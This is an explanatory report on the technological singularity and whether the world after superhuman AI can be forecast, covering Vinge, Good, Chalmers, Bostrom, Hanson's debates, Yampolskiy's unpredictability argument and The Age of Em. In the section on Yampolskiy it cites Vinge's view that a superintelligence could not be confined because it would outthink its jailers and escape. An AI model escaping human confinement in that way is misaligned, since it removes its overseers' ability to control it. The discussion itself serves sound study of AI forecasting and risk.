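# Uncertainty before and after a technological singularity

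## What the singularity is and what kinds of uncertainty surround it

A technological singularity is a proposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and existing models of the future fail. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded an early use of the word in a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. The two had discussed the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quoted that passage and listed nine meanings that later writers have given the term. Several concern growth, such as technology improving exponentially or faster, or better tools speeding up the making of still better tools. Others concern the arrival of a new kind of mind. The one Sandberg calls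 the "prediction horizon" concerns the forecaster, whose present knowledge and experience are no longer enough to predict anything.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term widely known with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In mathematics, a singularity is often a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and Sandberg complains that people have dismissed the whole idea as unphysical for that reason. Vinge told critics in 1998 that he had never claimed that anything becomes infinite. He liked the metaphor because it suggests a point where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. This is a fairly modest claim, since someone might still find a better model.

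### The intelligence explosion

The mechanism most writers have in mind comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He wanted it to happen, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

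The philosopher David Chalmers later turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on the argument, restates them. The first premise is that there will be human-level AI within centuries. The second is that if there is human-level AI, AI above the human level will follow within decades. The third is that if there is AI above the human level, there will be superintelligence, a system as far beyond the cleverest humans as humans are beyond a mouse, within further decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where defeaters include catastrophes, resource shortages, and a decision by the intelligent systems not to build successors.

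The commentator Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of improvements need not add up to much. If gains halve with each generation, running 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, their total never passes 20. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out because they require each generation to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real systems would keep making gains of that size, which Chalmers accepts is a fair question. By his count, about four of the 26 commentaries wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, about seven wholeheartedly rejected it, and the rest fell in between.

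Good's and Chalmers's definitions both describe a rise in capability, and neither mentions prediction. A reader could accept every step of that rise and still believe that people today can predict much about where it leads.

### Three claims under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this separation explicit in 1998. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and received thirteen comments. Bostrom found three distinct claims in the idea and named them. Verticality is the claim that technological change becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far more capable than human ones come into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that people today cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is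 much stronger than saying people now know little about the later world, because it means that such knowledge is impossible to obtain.

Superintelligence could arrive without very fast change. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, observed that most people will grant the possibility of superhuman machines over a billion years, and that what set Vinge apart was the belief that they would arrive within decades and remake the world within a few years more. Vinge regarded this speed as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, because computers run simulations faster than brains do and he expected progress to speed up to match. Hanson raised two objections in the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). First, progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years until about a century ago, while the speed of the human brain stayed the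 same. Second, over the following century computers became vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it. These facts show that processor speed and the rate of progress have not always risen together. A sudden acceleration is still possible, since computers may have to pass some threshold before they matter, as the programmer Hal Finney replied at the time.

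Fast change could also come without superintelligence. Bostrom's example was mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble almost anything from molecules. He expected it to make progress very fast by present standards. But he and Vinge agreed that human designers would still have to work out what to build, and that the difficulty of designing complex machines and medical instruments would slow progress for years.

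The most important case for forecasting is one where change is fast, superintelligence exists, and Unpredictability is false. Bostrom thought this quite possible. Finney argued for it using a comparison usually made against it, that humans will be to superintelligence as insects are to humans. He pointed out that insects predict humans rather well in the respects that concern them. Butterflies rightly avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans without understanding human thought. By analogy, people might foresee some simple things about superintelligent agents while understanding almost nothing of their mental lives. The argument shows that it is possible to predict some of what an agent will do without understanding its mind. It is less helpful for determining which things people could foresee, since they might miss important developments,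 just as locusts could not foresee the invention of insecticide.

Vinge's position in the 1998 exchange was milder than his reputation suggests. He held that superhuman intelligence is plausible fairly soon, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is weaker than claiming that nothing can be known, although Vinge added that his intuition still favoured the stronger version. Hanson grew impatient with the vagueness and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans.

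Some later definitions restore unpredictability. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes it one of four elements, and argues that we can expect profound change even if we cannot name the new ideas and intentions of superintelligent beings. Bostrom considered it a mistake to define the term this way. If the first two claims came true and the third did not, people could have a purely verbal argument about whether a singularity had occurred. More importantly, someone who fully accepts Unpredictability has no reason to try to make a singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the consequences of any present action.

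### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Uncertainty about the future can mean several things. One is risk, where people know the probability of each outcome but not which one will occur. For example, a player rolling a fair die knows that the chance of a five is one in six.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that nobody knows any of the probabilities. Suppose a woman opens the first shop of its kind in a small town. She can list the possible outcomes (it fails, barely survives or does well), but there is no record of similar shops to work out the odds from.

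Deep uncertainty is broader. People face it when they do not know, or cannot agree on, which model fits the situation, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. For example, a couple deciding whether to move abroad with their children may have no good account of how a move shapes a child, be unable to put odds on the new job lasting, and disagree about how much a better school is worth if the grandparents are a flight away. More data about the job market would help them estimate the odds but would not resolve the other two difficulties.

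Researchers often divide uncertainty into five levels. At the first, the outcome is practically certain. At the second, people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. At the third, they can rank futures by likelihood but cannot say how much likelier one is than another. Deep uncertainty starts at the fourth level, where people can list plausible futures but cannot rank them, and at the fifth they cannot list them either.

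A standing objection to distinguishing these kinds of uncertainty comes from the Bayesian view of probability as a degree of belief. On that view, a person can always state a credence, the probability they give to a claim, even when the event has no precedent. The shopkeeper can therefore state odds, though their reliability is in doubt. The usual decision rule multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and it gives an answer whether the probabilities came from a century of insurance records or from a guess.

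### Who is uncertain, and when

People who call the world after a singularity unpredictable often don't say who is doing the predicting. In this report, "before" and "after" refer to the transition, the period in which AI surpasses humans at AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

Someone alive today can make forecasts about the years before the transition, such as how much electricity data centres will use next year, and about the years after it, such as what form of government most people will live under a decade after the transition. People alive in that later decade will also be uncertain about the year ahead of them. Discussions of the singularity tend to confuse these three kinds of uncertainty, especially present uncertainty about the later world and the uncertainty of the people who will live in it.

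Our uncertainty now about the years after a singularity can differ greatly from the uncertainty of the people living in those years. Suppose a forecaster today can think of fifty forms of government that might follow the transition and has no reason to favour any, and so gives each a credence of 2 per cent. Someone living after the transition knows which form it is and, if it is stable, can be nearly sure that it will still be there next year. Similarly, a ten-year-old has little idea what work she will do at forty, but at forty she will know well enough what she is doing next month. Great uncertainty now about the years after the transition is therefore no evidence that those years will be chaotic, although they might be. If change keeps accelerating, the people living then may also find their next year hard to foresee.

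Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the same mailing list, accepted part of this. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, and wrote that "augmented participants might take it in stride". Michael Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, had argued that if approaching the singularity raises people's intelligence, their ability to imagine what comes next should grow too, so the horizon should recede as they move towards it.

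But Vinge kept the word "singularity", because a horizon implies that the same person is there to look from both sides. He compared the change to the development of a four-cell embryo into a human child. The child in some sense includes the embryo, but it would be odd to describe this development as the embryo's view getting wider. Vinge's doubt about personal identity doesn't undermine the distinction between the forecasts. If anything, it makes the distinction sharper, since the people who find the later world easy to predict may not be anyone alive now, and today's forecaster can't use their knowledge either way.

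A forecast for a calendar year, such as one of the economy in 2045, usually averages over futures in which the singularity has happened by then and futures in which it has not. Since forecasts of its arrival still differ widely, two people can disagree about 2045 while agreeing on what each sort of future would look like. There are also large unknowns in the years before the singularity, including whether it will come at all. When Vinge ranked the possibilities in September 1998, he put a very abrupt takeoff first and, second, a future in which there is no singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems.

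### How the years after may differ, and four positions

A forecast made today about the years after the transition may differ from one about the years before it in several ways. The process that generates the data may change (a structural break, in statistics), so that a model fitted to earlier years stops working. Relevant data are missing, since nobody has observed a world after such a transition. The main actors may be far more capable than the forecaster. Some events may be of kinds that nobody has yet thought of (a problem called unawareness), and a forecaster can at most reserve some probability for them under a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list". The forecast's errors may also never be scored, if no one is in a position to compare it with the outcome and learn from the difference.

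Writers who weigh these differences take four main positions. The event horizon thesis, which LessWrong's *Singularity* associates with Vinge, is that the world after superintelligence is unpredictable in a way that no earlier change was. Others reply that physics, economics and the science of minds will still apply, so people can already work out some of that world's features. A third view, known as Vingean uncertainty, is that a forecaster may be unable to say what a more capable agent will do but still be fairly sure what it will achieve. Finally, those who see the problem as one of deep uncertainty prefer not to base plans on any single probability, and look for actions that work tolerably well across many different futures.

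## The view that nothing can be known beyond superhuman intelligence

The event horizon thesis holds that people today cannot foresee the world after superintelligence, and that earlier inventions such as the printing press and the steam engine created no comparable barrier. The thesis owes most to *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the word "singularity" widely known. Vinge described the event as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He did forecast the years before it, expecting automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. But he said he had only analogies for what the world would be like a month or two afterwards.

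Vinge's main analogy was the rise of humans among the animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. A species of moth becomes better camouflaged because birds eat the moths that stand out, and this takes many generations. A person who wants to hide in a wood can imagine wearing several coats and choose one in a minute. Vinge claimed that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, because they can try things out in their heads. He argued that machines able to run such trials much faster than humans would create a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

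Vinge did not think that speed alone would make the world after the singularity unknowable. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", whereas "strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought the best guesses about that world would come from considering strong superhumanity, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

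The closest thing to evidence in Vinge's essay is the experience of science-fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but Vinge reported that they now felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even stories about interplanetary empires seemed to need characters beyond human understanding. However, writing a novel requires detailed foresight, because the novelist has to supply motives and conversations. Someone who fails at that could still have a reasonable credence about whether any humans will be alive. Vinge himself predicted that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, which is a claim about the world after superhuman intelligence arrives.

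### The copying argument

A more rigorous argument starts from the idea that anyone who could predict a superior agent perfectly could also imitate it. LessWrong, a discussion site whose users write about reasoning and AI, has a short version. In chess, with a player called Anna and a program that beats her, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that Anna can predict the program's move in every position.
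2. Then she can play that move herself whenever she faces the position.
3. So she plays as well as the program.
4. But the program plays better than she does.
5. So there are some positions in which she cannot predict its move.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Yampolskiy turned this view into a formal claim about superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. That is impossible, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

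The argument is sound for perfect prediction, provided that the predictor can act on the predictions in time. Suppose Anna has the chess program's code, a pencil and unlimited patience. She could work out every move by hand, but she would still lose any game played with a clock. A defender of the argument could reply that Anna, the code and the pencil together form a system as good at chess as the program, only slower. That seems right to me, but it means that the argument limits only what people can predict quickly and unaided.

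The more important limit is that the result only rules out predicting every move correctly. Suppose Anna guesses the program's move correctly 95 per cent of the time and her mistakes are independent of each other. Her chance of getting a whole 40-move game right is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent. She predicts the program very well, yet in most games she would depart from its play at least once, and one bad move can lose a game. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that his result doesn't rule out doing better than chance.

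The argument also leaves predictions about results untouched. Anna can be nearly certain that she will lose. Yampolskiy gives real cases of the same kind, including Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion. Its developers did not know which move it would choose on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. (Vingean uncertainty, the third of the four positions, is built on this contrast.)

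Finally, the argument applies equally to a club chess player facing a grandmaster, and nobody thinks an event horizon separates those two. The event horizon thesis requires superintelligence to differ in kind from earlier advances, so its supporters need another argument to show that it does.

Yampolskiy's proposal for measuring unpredictability makes it look even more like a matter of degree. He suggests using Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. In its usual form, if an observer has credences P(h) in some hypotheses and then observes d, the surprise in bits is

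$$S=\sum_h P(h\mid d)\,\log_2\frac{P(h\mid d)}{P(h)}.$$

If Anna is 50 per cent confident that the program is preparing an attack on her king, and its next move raises this to 90 per cent, the surprise is about 0.53 bits. If the move doesn't change her confidence, the surprise is zero. Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This rule fails in noughts and crosses, because an adult who knows the game already plays perfectly, and a superintelligence would have no cleverer moves that could surprise her. The gap matters most where there are many good moves that the weaker player has not considered.

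Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. The copying argument alone doesn't establish this, because a designer doesn't have to know which action a system will take if every action open to it is harmless. Similarly, Anna doesn't need to predict the program's moves to know that they will all be legal. The conclusion also requires that nobody can restrict a superintelligence to harmless actions. Vinge held something close to this, arguing that confinement is impractical because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually find a way out.

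### Stronger grounds for doubt

Some of the other reasons to expect the later world to be unpredictable would apply even to a forecaster as clever as the agents she was forecasting. One comes from the theory of computation. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given kind of behaviour, such as ever printing a particular word. The physicist Stephen Wolfram made a related claim, called computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. If the later world is like such a program, nobody can know its details until they happen.

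Both results are more limited than they first appear. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can often determine whether a particular program has a given property, especially if they wrote it with that in mind. Whether anyone could build a superintelligence that can be analysed this way is a separate question. Irreducibility applies to a system's details. Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, and found that some irreducible ones become predictable when described coarsely. They built simpler automata that reproduced the originals' large-scale behaviour without the small-scale detail. Similarly, a traffic engineer can predict the morning jam without knowing where any particular car will be.

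A second reason for this view is that superhuman agents may use concepts that people lack. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, call an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" when it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form plans that people would not recognise beforehand as likely to succeed. A tenth-century general listing the ways an enemy might surprise him could not have included radio, even if he was a genius, because he had no idea that there was anything of the kind to discover.

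This is more serious than failing to guess a move, because it affects which possibilities the forecaster considers as well as the odds she gives them. With this problem, called unawareness, she has little to guide her in deciding how much credence to reserve for a catch-all hypothesis. How serious it is depends on the subject. The same researchers suggest that human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood, probably holds many surprises, while chemistry holds fewer. For example, even a very clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

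The tenth-century example gives good reason to expect large surprises, but it counts against the event horizon thesis's claim that no earlier change was comparable. If people in the tenth century could not foresee the twentieth, then unforeseeable concepts are not new. SF Encyclopedia mentions a similar view, that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted today's world of phones and networks.

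Values may change as well. Vinge argued that the ordinary frame of good and evil depends on separate, stable minds that communicate slowly. If minds can copy parts of themselves and merge with others, some forecasts lose their meaning. Suppose someone asks whether there will be fewer murders in 2100. If a killer destroys one of a person's four copies, and the other three absorb its memories from a backup made that morning, it is unclear whether that counts as a murder, and more evidence would not help the forecaster decide. Many other questions would still make sense, such as how much energy the later civilisation uses, and Vinge expected some notions of ethics to survive.

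The last ground for this view concerns worlds with many powerful agents and no common goal. Knowing what an agent wants helps to predict the result when one agent is in charge, but it helps less when many agents get in each other's way. Everyone who trades shares wants to make money, but knowing this hardly helps to predict next month's prices. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies to critics two years later, Vinge imagined billions of connected reasoning systems, many of them superhuman, which merge to work on large problems and later break up into smaller minds. A forecaster could not assume that the same agents would exist at the start and end of a year. Vinge introduced the scenario, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability", and then used it to argue that the world after the singularity need not be cruel.

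Of these, the problem of missing concepts worries me most, because it makes every forecast less reliable by an amount the forecaster cannot estimate well. But even together, these grounds do not establish that nothing can be known. They make some questions very hard and a few meaningless, but they barely affect others.

### The black-hole metaphor

The thesis takes its name from the physics of black holes, and the metaphor has caused some confusion. In a 1983 magazine article, Vinge compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". LessWrong instead compares it to the event horizon, the boundary beyond which no light can escape. An article quoted in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* combined the two by placing the singularity at the black hole's edge.

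A black hole's horizon and its singularity are different places, and physics predicts well what happens at the horizon. According to Physics Today's *Introducing the black hole*, an observer who follows collapsing matter through the horizon will meet ever stronger tidal forces that eventually tear him apart, and the final collapse comes a finite time after he crosses. But according to *Xenology*, an introduction to the scientific study of extraterrestrial life, the standard model of a black hole has a point at the centre where density becomes infinite and the known laws of physics break down, and the horizon hides this point from view.

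The two images support different claims about the future. If the singularity is like a black hole's event horizon, people before it cannot observe what comes after, but their theories may still hold there. All forecasting has this limit, since nobody can observe the future, and people still make predictions from what they know about how things work. If the singularity is like the centre of the black hole, the theories fail. This is a much stronger claim and is closer to what Vinge meant by discarding old models.

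The stronger claim, that nothing can be known beyond superhuman intelligence, has to be argued separately for each theory. A theory of wages could fail while the conservation of energy still held, and someone may then find a better theory of wages. Hanson replied to Vinge that the view ahead fades into a fog, as it always has, which amounts to denying that all theories fail at once.

Taken literally, the horizon metaphor even suggests some optimism about forecasting. According to the *Physics Today* article, the details of the matter that falls in are washed out, and physicists believe that mass, electric charge and angular momentum are enough to determine the black hole's final form. An outsider can therefore describe the result while knowing almost nothing about what went in. Whether societies behave like this is an open question, but the metaphor gives no reason to think that they don't.

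### How Vinge restated the claim

Vinge's wording varied a good deal over the years. He put the strong claim most plainly in a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, where he said that the event is called a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". By 1998, after the commentators Hanson had invited criticized unknowability more than anything else, Vinge was defending "qualitatively less understandable", which he called the mild form of the claim.

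Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He added that he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human's but would have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by vast unconscious processing. People already rely on unconscious processing for much of their thinking, so they can imagine such a creature fairly well.

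Hanson was mostly satisfied and concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked the word. He granted that future minds might have radically different styles of cognition, then turned to timing. Vinge (2005) kept the milder wording in the slides for a later talk, which describe what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

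The two writers most useful to the strong claim therefore don't offer much of a defence of it. Vinge held it as an intuition and had no decisive argument for it, and Yampolskiy's 2019 paper explicitly allows for some prediction. Others on the mailing list seemed to go further. In July 1998 Hanson complained that two members were rejecting all inquiry into the later world because they thought nothing about it could be known. One of them, Dan Clemmensen, answered that he had enjoyed Hanson's forecast but that it rested on unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be organised and what it would want. This is a fair objection to a particular forecast, and someone can make it without believing that every forecast is worthless.

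### Whether anyone could steer the outcome

Bostrom was right that someone who fully accepts the strong claim has no reason to try to make the singularity go well. But this does not show that the claim is false, because people may in fact be unable to influence the outcome. The objection applies mainly to those who hold the strong claim and also recommend ways of making the singularity safer, because they cannot consistently do both. It also concerns only effects on the world after the singularity. Someone who accepts the strong claim could still want to delay the singularity for the sake of the years before it.

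The mild claim does not have this problem, because influencing the future does not require much knowledge when the stakes are high. Suppose a policy raises the chance that humanity survives from 50 to 51 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, the policy would save 80 million lives in expectation, even though the forecaster is still almost completely unsure whether humanity will survive.

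Vinge acted as though only the mild claim were true. In the 1993 essay he wrote that people are "the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, and he compared them to people who set off an avalanche. In 1998 he said that if the transition is gradual, thinking about what superhumans might be like is a matter of life and death. In 2005 he hoped the transition would take years, and feared that one completed in less than 100 hours might be beyond rational planning. On his view, then, people's ability to influence the outcome depends partly on the speed of the transition.

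The belief that the future is unknowable may also change what people do. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, argues that when people treat what lies beyond an imagined event horizon as unknowable, they begin to admire haste and call reckless behaviour decisive. This is an observation about attitudes, and the foundation gives no measurements to support it. If it is right, the belief could do harm even if nobody has a good argument for it.

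Knowing which way to steer the transition is a harder problem. Vinge admitted that the right direction may not be clear, and his own favourite proposal is an example. He wanted more research into amplifying human intelligence, partly so that people could keep up with events as the transition approached. His friend Mike Gannis objected that human brains carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, and that machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted that this was a real danger, and suggested encouraging public research and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. If Gannis is right and these precautions fail, amplifying human intelligence would make the transition more dangerous.

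## The view that physics, economics and the science of minds still apply

Some of today's theories might still be true and useful after a singularity. Robin Hanson defended this view against Vinge in 1998. He accepted that the next century would probably bring a wider variety of minds, including people who had moved into computers and sped themselves up, and that this might make forecasting somewhat harder than it already is. But he saw "no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond". If Hanson is right, a forecaster today can know something about broad limits, such as how much energy a civilisation could get from the Sun, while knowing almost nothing about details such as fashions a decade after the transition.

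Hanson also pointed out that Vinge relied on present theories himself. Vinge inferred from current ideas about minds and computers that later minds would be strange. Someone who reasons this way can't also hold that every present theory fails beyond the singularity.

### Goldfish and insects

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that this comparison places all creatures on a single scale of intelligence, where none can understand those far above it. He thought the theories of language, logic and computation instead suggest a sharp division between narrow systems and general ones. A pocket calculator that only does arithmetic can never sort a list of names, but a slow old computer can run almost any program that a fast new one can, given enough time and memory.

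Hanson argued that a mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another mind depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish cannot understand humans in this way because they seem to have no abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have sciences of mind, so they may be able to understand superhumans in general terms. Hanson allowed that understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop these concepts or have them explained.

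One difficulty is that a person who needs ten thousand years to follow a plan doesn't understand it in any useful sense. Hanson answered that groups already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, gave the example of a Boeing 747, which he had heard no one person fully understands.

A more serious difficulty is that understanding something doesn't always make it predictable. A meteorologist understands storms well but can't say whether there will be one on a given afternoon next spring. And if understanding the later world requires new concepts, today's forecaster doesn't have them, even if somebody could explain them to her afterwards. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that superhuman minds are incomprehensible than against the claim that their world is hard to predict.

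Vinge had no decisive argument against Hanson and apologised that several of his intuitions depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. On 19 September 1998, near the end of the mailing-list discussion that followed, he also argued that the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb earlier technological change, but that the coming change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. This argument partly assumes what is in dispute. If the important step between chimpanzees and humans was the arrival of general language and abstract thought, as Hanson believed, there may be no second step of the same kind.

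Finney's comparison with insects doesn't require people to understand superhuman minds. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he first asked what could count as success for a creature that probably understands nothing. An insect's instincts still amount to a model of the world, including where to find flowers and when to flee. Finney thought the fair test was whether this model, in its own terms, works when applied to humans. A butterfly has no category for a collector with a net, but it treats him as a possible threat and flies away, which is often correct.

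This shows that a crude model can work when something new resembles something the model already covers. But butterflies evolved to flee from large animals long before people began catching them with nets, and people have no comparable history with superhuman minds. Finney also chose insects that have done well around humans, and species wiped out by human activity would be less encouraging examples.

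People also want to know more than butterflies do. People who knew only when to keep out of the way would know very little about whether they could own a house or whether their votes would count after the transition.

### What known limits exclude

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who also commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, considered an event predictable to the extent that people can give different probabilities to different outcomes. Predictions are rarely certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified very high confidence that he would.

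This definition needs care because a forecaster can get unequal probabilities just by choosing how to divide the outcomes. If she knows nothing about the governments of the later world, she can sort them into monarchies and everything else and give each a half, or into fifty kinds and give monarchy 2 per cent. Nielsen's best examples avoid this because they concern outcomes that deserve almost no probability however she sorts the rest.

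The first is signalling faster than light. Special relativity implies that anyone who could do this could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible and good reasons to reject it, so Nielsen thought it very likely that even a dominant AI could not signal faster than light. If he is right, a civilisation will have to wait at least twenty years for a reply from a colony ten light years away.

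Nielsen's second example is that quantum mechanics forbids any machine that could copy an unknown quantum state, which is the full physical description of a particle. Two groups of researchers proved this in 1982, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. (Ordinary computer files can still be copied, so this limit would protect a mind from being copied only if the mind depended on unknown quantum states.) Nielsen concluded that people may still discover important limits on future technology by working out what their present theories imply.

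The last example comes from computer science. A computer can easily work out the output of a logic circuit from its diagram and inputs. In the problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description stands for an enormous circuit, and the work grows very quickly with the length of the description. Nielsen stated that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve this problem efficiently. This has been proved for ordinary computers. Researchers expect it to be true for quantum computers but have not proved it, so that part of the claim was too strong.

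Being cleverer or faster helps little with problems of this kind. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2 to the power of n steps. A machine a trillion times faster than today's could handle problems only about 40 units larger in the same time, because 2 to the power of 40 is about a trillion.

These examples persuaded Vinge, who agreed in his reply to Nielsen that some clear goals are unattainable. He had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively.

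Nielsen doubted that this method would reveal much about politics and society. For example, the speed of light limits how quickly a government can hear from a distant colony, but it doesn't determine whether the colonists can vote. He described his own constraints as "arguably not so interesting", and was unsure whether people could say much about how later institutions would evolve, since scientists already find this hard to forecast in existing societies.

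Economics is the most likely way to fill some of this gap. The philosopher Max More argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so its effects would spread gradually. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent. His argument is strongest if superintelligences are few, and he accepted that change would come faster if they were widespread. The argument also depends on humans and their firms remaining necessary.

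### *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the fullest attempt to describe a world after the transition with ordinary social science. It describes a world of brain emulations, or "ems", which engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain and building a computer model that processes signals through the same features and connections. A good enough em would behave much as the original person did, and an employer could talk to it and persuade it to do useful work. Hanson guesses that ems will arrive within about a century and will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale.

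He makes two further assumptions that allow present theories to apply to ems: brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, and other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems appear. Ems therefore think and feel like humans, although they can copy themselves and run at different speeds.

Hanson then applies standard theories to this world, starting with physics and engineering, then economics, then sociology and psychology. When a detail is uncertain, he chooses the most likely value or a simple one. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. According to a passage on the economics site Econlib, he sets hopes and fears aside at first because he thinks people can't usefully discuss how to influence the future until they know what will happen if they don't try to.

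One of his central predictions is that wages will fall almost to the cost of keeping an em running. Suppose the hardware, power and cooling for an em accountant cost 2 dollars an hour and firms pay accountants 30. Anyone who can copy a good em accountant can then make 28 dollars an hour from each copy, so the number of copies grows. This pushes the wage down, and copying stays profitable until the wage is not much above 2 dollars. The supply of human labour can't grow this quickly because a human worker takes about twenty years to raise.

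Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will be within about a factor of four of hardware costs once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks are available. He accepts that strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent this, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

Hanson also predicts that most ems will live in a few very dense cities. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals travel between them in less than their reaction time. For humans this is roughly a tenth of a second. A typical em runs a thousand times faster and so reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. If c is the speed of light, t is human reaction time and s is how many times faster the em runs, the greatest distance that allows a signal to go there and back in time is

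$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2s}=\frac{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}\times 0.1\ \text{s}}{2\times 1000}=15\ \text{km},$$

which is the figure Hanson gives. Ems who work together must therefore keep their hardware close together, and he expects cooling pipes to take up about half the volume of their cities. So a limit of the kind Nielsen described can have consequences for society after all.

Both predictions rely on very few facts about human nature. The argument about wages applies to any workers that are cheap to copy in a competitive market, and the argument about cities applies to any fast minds that benefit from quick conversation. Other parts of the book are less robust. Hanson expects ems to be more religious than people today, more often married and more inclined to get up early, because he associates these traits with productivity. These associations come from studies of humans in particular societies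 and could disappear among copies living in virtual reality.

### How long the forecast lasts

The early em era that the book describes may last only a year or two before "something even stranger" follows, according to its *Introduction*. Hanson bases this partly on the pattern of earlier economic eras. But an em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience one or two thousand years in that time.

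Hanson reached a similar figure in a different way in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He estimated that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so it would double twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months.

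The length of the em era depends heavily on how far ordinary AI has come when ems arrive. If nine tenths of the work were already done, only two doublings would remain and the era would last two months. Progress in AI since 2016 makes Hanson's estimate that ordinary AI would take centuries look much too long. Ordinary AI may well arrive before ems, in which case there would be no em era of the kind he describes.

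Even if ems come first, Hanson doesn't claim to see past their era. He told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the economy will then change again to "something new, I know not what". Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of *The Age of Em* describes the book as too conservative to tackle later eras in which more unusual beings may dominate. Vinge made a related point in 1998, writing in the posts of Finney and colleagues that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, meaning human-like minds that run faster. *The Age of Em* is therefore evidence that the world just after a transition could be partly predictable, but it hardly tests Vinge's claim about minds of a different kind.

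### Objections from readers who accept the premise

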